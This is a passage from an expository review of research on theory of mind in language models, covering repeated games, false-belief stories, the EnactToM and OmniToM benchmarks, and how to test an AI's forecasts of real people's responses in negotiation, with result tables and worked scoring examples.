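|---|---|---|---|
| Simple program | 97.4% | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Llama 2 70B | 96.8% | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 96.7% | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distilled 32B | 63.7% | 0.54 | 0.07 |

A player who chooses at random earns 0 per round on average and a perfect player earns 1, so random play has a regret of 1 per round. Llama 2 did hardly better than this, although it predicted almost all of its opponent's moves correctly. If it had played the best reply to each prediction, it would have lost reward only in the 3.2% of rounds where the prediction was wrong. In those rounds it would have tied or lost, earning 1.5 less than a win on average, so its regret would have been 0.032 × 1.5, or about 0.05 per round.

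The experiment clearly separates prediction from action, but it is weak evidence that Llama 2 had a model of its opponent. After fifty rounds of "rock", a system trained to continue text can predict another "rock" by copying. Mixtral's accuracy also depended on how the researchers obtained its predictions. It was 96.7% when they used the probabilities for the next word, 59.6% when they asked a question, and 33.5%, no better than guessing, when the model reasoned first.

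A language model can have an accurate model of its opponent and still choose a poor move. Riemer and colleagues told a newer model, Llama 3 70B, what its opponent was about to play. Its regret was still 0.24 per round, almost three times that of the simple program, which had to learn both the opponent's habits and the rewards. At least part of the difficulty was working out the best reply from a long prompt.

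The distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, a model trained for reasoning, showed the reverse pattern, playing better than the simple program but often predicting the opponent wrongly when asked. A player can learn that playing paper keeps winning without forming any expectation about the other player. Riemer and colleagues accept this because they define functional theory of mind as a capability and do not require an explicit model of the other agent.

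### People and language models in the same games

*Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Elif Akata and colleagues with a game in which two players want to choose the same option but prefer different ones. People usually take turns. GPT-4 could predict that its partner would alternate, but it kept choosing the option it preferred. It coordinated better when Akata and colleagues prompted it to predict its partner's move before choosing, a method they called *social chain-of-thought*.

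*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested this prompt in an inspection game, in which an employee decides whether to work or shirk while an employer decides whether to inspect. The employee does well by anticipating the employer's choice. Sixty-seven people and at least 49 runs of each language model played the employee for 150 rounds. The employer was an algorithm that adjusted to the employee's choices and predicted how the employee would react to its own choices.

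| Player in the inspection game | Rounds in which it worked | Rounds in which it changed its choice | Average payoff (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 34% | 46% | 0.545 |
| GPT-5 | 34% | 53% | 0.533 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5% | 4% | 0.371 |
| GPT-4.1, predicting first | 47% | 70% | 0.556 |
| DeepSeek | 1% | 0.4% | 0.359 |
| DeepSeek, predicting first | 40% | 39% | 0.502 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, predicting first | 23% | 22% | 0.448 |

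GPT-5, which reasons before answering without any special prompt, earned about as much as people did, and GPT-4.1 did too when prompted to predict first. This prompt improved every model Sohail and colleagues tried it on, and raised Gemini's payoff by more than half.

They attribute the improvement to better reasoning about the opponent, but the predictions only partly support this. GPT-4.1 predicted the employer's choice more often than chance, DeepSeek did no better than chance, and Gemini did worse. DeepSeek and Gemini still earned much more than they had without the prompt, probably because they had become less predictable. Without the prompt, DeepSeek shirked in nearly every round, which an adaptive employer can easily exploit. Across the groups, including people, those that changed their choices more often tended to earn more. An agent can therefore earn more by varying its moves, even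 if its model of the opponent is wrong.

Sohail and colleagues also fitted several possible strategies to each group's choices. *Influence play*, in which a player tracks the opponent's past choices and considers how the opponent will react to the player's own, best described both people and GPT-5. Simulations of this strategy reproduced people's choices well. For GPT-5, the simulated player changed its choice in 43% of rounds and the real one in 53%, so influence play does not fully account for the model's choices.

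Their other game was rock-paper-scissors, with 184 people and an opponent that reasoned at level zero, one or two. Each participant played 40 rounds against each level. For the language models, the researchers replaced the names of the moves with the letters J, Q and Z, because the usual names elicit habitual responses from models. GPT-5 earned more than people against every kind of opponent. People's average payoff fell by about 0.03 with each step up in the opponent's level and DeepSeek's fell by 0.23, while GPT-5's rose by 0.06.

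This is much better play than Riemer and colleagues found with older models, and it came from adapting to opponents that also adapted. However, people had three seconds for each choice and had to remember earlier rounds, while the models received the history in writing. The opponents were also algorithms with fixed rules, so GPT-5 may have found patterns in their moves without considering what they expected. Sohail and colleagues found no reliable link within any group between how often players adapted to the opponent's true level and how much they earned. The results therefore show that GPT-5 could beat these opponents, but not how it did so.

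### Scores of newer models

GPT-5 has largely overcome the problems earlier models had with simple false-belief stories. In an experiment published in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), models read a story from a psychological study of adults and estimated the probability that a character would look in each container. People who know where an object really is tend to overestimate the chance that an uninformed person will look there, a bias psychologists call the curse of knowledge. GPT-5 showed no sign of this bias, giving about 100% to the container where the character had reason to look and 0% to the object's true location. GPT-4o gave the correct container only 43% in one condition and about 77% in others.

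More varied tests are still difficult. On *OmniToM* (2026), a benchmark of explicit belief modelling, GPT-5 scores between 73 and 96, depending on the type of story and question. Van Duijn and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Gong and colleagues in which accuracy on three theory-of-mind tests tended to fall as models reasoned for longer. They also describe Decrypto, a word-guessing game from 2025 in which language models did worse than both people and a simple program based on word similarity. Models trained for reasoning did worse than older models without such training.

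*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models act on beliefs in a simulated home. Several agents must move objects to the right places, but each can enter only certain rooms, has private information and can send few messages. An agent may have to work out what a partner cannot see and tell the partner in time. The researchers wrote such requirements in the form K_A(K_B(φ)), which means that agent A knows that agent B knows the fact φ. At the end, they asked each agent about the others' knowledge, such as what state a partner thinks the fridge is in. They excluded tasks that agents could not complete even when every agent had all the information, so trouble moving around the home should not explain the failures.

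The table gives average results over three attempts for four of the seven models.

| Model | Standard set: tasks completed | Standard set: belief questions correct | Hard set: tasks completed | Hard set: belief questions correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Pro | 39.2% | 27.5% | 6.7% | 63.3% |
| Gemini-Flash | 42.5% | 27.5% | 4.2% | 42.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5% | 17.5% | 3.3% | 44.2% |
| o3 | 12.5% | 34.2% | 5.0% | 52.5% |

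Juneja and colleagues emphasise that none of the seven models completed any hard task in all three attempts, although the models correctly answered an average of 45% of the belief questions on those tasks. In a sample of failures they examined by hand, 93% involved poor coordination of knowledge, such as withholding information a partner needed.

The hard set exaggerates the gap between answering and acting. Juneja and colleagues generated it by giving a program examples, 90% of which were tasks that current models had failed. A model that completes 6.7% of tasks per attempt would also almost never complete the same task three times in a row (0.067³ is about 0.0003). On the standard set, both Gemini models scored higher on tasks than on belief questions, and GPT-5.4 scored the same on both. The gap therefore depends heavily on which tasks and questions the researchers chose. But even on the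 standard set, no model in the table completed half of the tasks, so GPT-5's near-perfect answers about containers are a poor guide to how well recent models use what they know about a partner.

All these results describe models from 2025 and the first half of 2026. Later models may do better.

### Forecasting how a person will respond

None of these experiments required a language model to forecast how a real person would respond to its actions. The opponents were algorithms, the partners were simulated, and the people in the false-belief stories were fictional. Jiang and Wang (2026), in *The Social World Model Evaluation Gap*, looked for studies that had tested such forecasts. Their example is an assistant that negotiates on somebody's behalf. Before it makes a concession, it should be able to predict whether the other person will then accept. A good final deal does not prove that the assistant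 could predict this, because the other person might have accepted anyway.

They set three conditions for a direct test. The system or the experimenter must choose the action, a real person must respond to it, and the researchers must compare that response with a forecast that takes the action into account. They examined 113 works from 1999 to 2026 and could classify the main evaluation in 106.

| What the main evaluation measured | Works |
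|---|---|
| What another agent thinks or feels now | 25 |
| Whether the system achieved its goal | 40 |
| What followed actions in recorded data | 32 |
| How a real person responded to an action that the system or experimenter chose | 9 |

Only two of the nine works in the last row also scored a suitable forecast. One, from 2014, predicted how learners would respond to randomly chosen steps in a tutoring program. The other, from 2020, predicted how much people would trust a robot after seeing it succeed or fail at a randomly assigned task. Neither used a language model. Jiang and Wang also checked every experiment in the 25 works on language models and found none that met all three conditions.

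Recorded conversations cannot easily replace such experiments. Negotiators may concede mostly when they already expect agreement. A model trained on the records would learn that agreement follows concessions, even if a concession would make no difference in another situation. The records give P(Y | h, a), the probability of response Y after the conversation h and an action a that somebody chose. A negotiator needs P(Y | h, do(a)), the probability of Y if the negotiator takes action a regardless of what they would otherwise have done. *DialToM* (2026) separates questions about people's present mental states from forecasts of how a dialogue will continue. According to Jiang and Wang, the forecasts use recorded dialogues, so they cannot show what would have followed a different remark.

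The count depends on which works Jiang and Wang chose and how they classified them. A language model proposed the classifications, and an author who knew the hypothesis reviewed them. Another author then classified the most important cases without seeing the earlier decisions and identified the same two direct tests. Jiang and Wang had found both only in a late search aimed at such studies, so they may have missed others. They do not claim that their sample represents the whole field. Bourgin and colleagues, among others, have predicted people's gambling choices. These studies come close to meeting the conditions because experimenters chose the gambles and real people responded, but those people were not interacting with anyone.

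Jiang and Wang propose an experiment that would meet all three conditions. At a chosen point in a negotiation, the assistant sends one of two prepared messages, selected at random. One concedes an item, and the other repeats the offer with a reason. Before the message is sent, the model forecasts the probability that the person will accept. The researchers score the forecast using the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the person accepts and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.7 scores 0.09 if the person accepts and 0.49 if not.

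The model has to beat two simpler forecasters, one that uses only the conversation and one that uses only which message the person received. Suppose people accept 60% of concessions and 40% of repeated offers. A forecaster that always predicts 50% has an average score of 0.25. One that predicts 60% for every concession and 40% for every repeated offer does better, scoring 0.24, without using any information about the individual. The model must score below 0.24 to show that it has learned something about the person it is negotiating with.

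### What a test of accuracy needs

A test of an agent model's accuracy has to detect errors that ordinary scores miss. New items detect memorised answers, but changing only the names and objects in a familiar plot is not enough. Researchers also need versions in which a small change, such as making the bag transparent, reverses the correct answer, and they need to keep developers from training models on the items beforehand.

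True-belief controls reveal a fixed preference for outdated answers, like the one the 13B version of OLMo 2 showed after the word "thinks". Counting a story as correct only if the model gets both the false-belief and true-belief versions right lowers the score of a model with this bias.

Tests with unfamiliar kinds of agent reveal when a model expects everyone to behave like a typical person. Most characters in stories search where they have reason to look, and a model that has learned only this will pass the usual tests. A researcher could describe several occasions on which a character opened the nearest container first, regardless of what she had seen, and then ask the model where she will look next. Changing the agent had a large effect in Riemer and colleagues' tests, where the distilled DeepSeek model had a regret of 0.07 per round against opponents that always made the same move, but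 0.91 against a tit-for-tat opponent, whose moves depended on the model's own. The model predicted only 39% of the tit-for-tat opponent's moves, not much better than guessing.

A test that counts only right and wrong answers cannot detect overconfidence. Suppose 70% of people in some situation would look in the blue container. A model that gives blue a probability of 100% and one that gives it 70% both name the likelier container, so they do equally well on such a test. Their average Brier scores, where lower is better, are 0.30 and 0.21. GPT-5's answer of nearly 100% in the container story may be overconfident, but nobody can check this because the character is fictional. Probabilistic scoring requires many real choices, like those in the records of human decisions.

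Comparing a language model's score with the scores of simple rules shows when a high score doesn't require a model of the other agent. Llama 2 predicted its opponent's moves with 96.8% accuracy, but counting past moves gives 97.4%. The comparison should include the simplest rules that could score well on the particular test, such as always naming the last place mentioned, repeating the person's previous choice or predicting the average response.

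Interaction reveals when a language model can state a prediction but does not use it, provided that misjudging the partner lowers the model's score. Riemer and colleagues suggest measuring this drop in score by pairing the best strategy for one partner with another partner drawn at random. In rock-paper-scissors against opponents that each repeat a single move, the strategy suits the new opponent a third of the time and otherwise scores an average of 1.5 points per round less than the best strategy would, so the expected drop is 1 point. If the same strategy worked equally well with every partner, the drop would be 0, and good results would not show whether the model could tell partners apart.

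An interactive test should also include rounds in which the researchers tell the model what its partner will do. If it still chooses badly, as Llama 3 did, at least part of the problem is how it chooses, not what it expects. Researchers should record the model's forecasts as well as its rewards, because one can improve while the other gets worse. In the 2014 tutoring study, a better model of the learners led to a teaching strategy that earned less reward.
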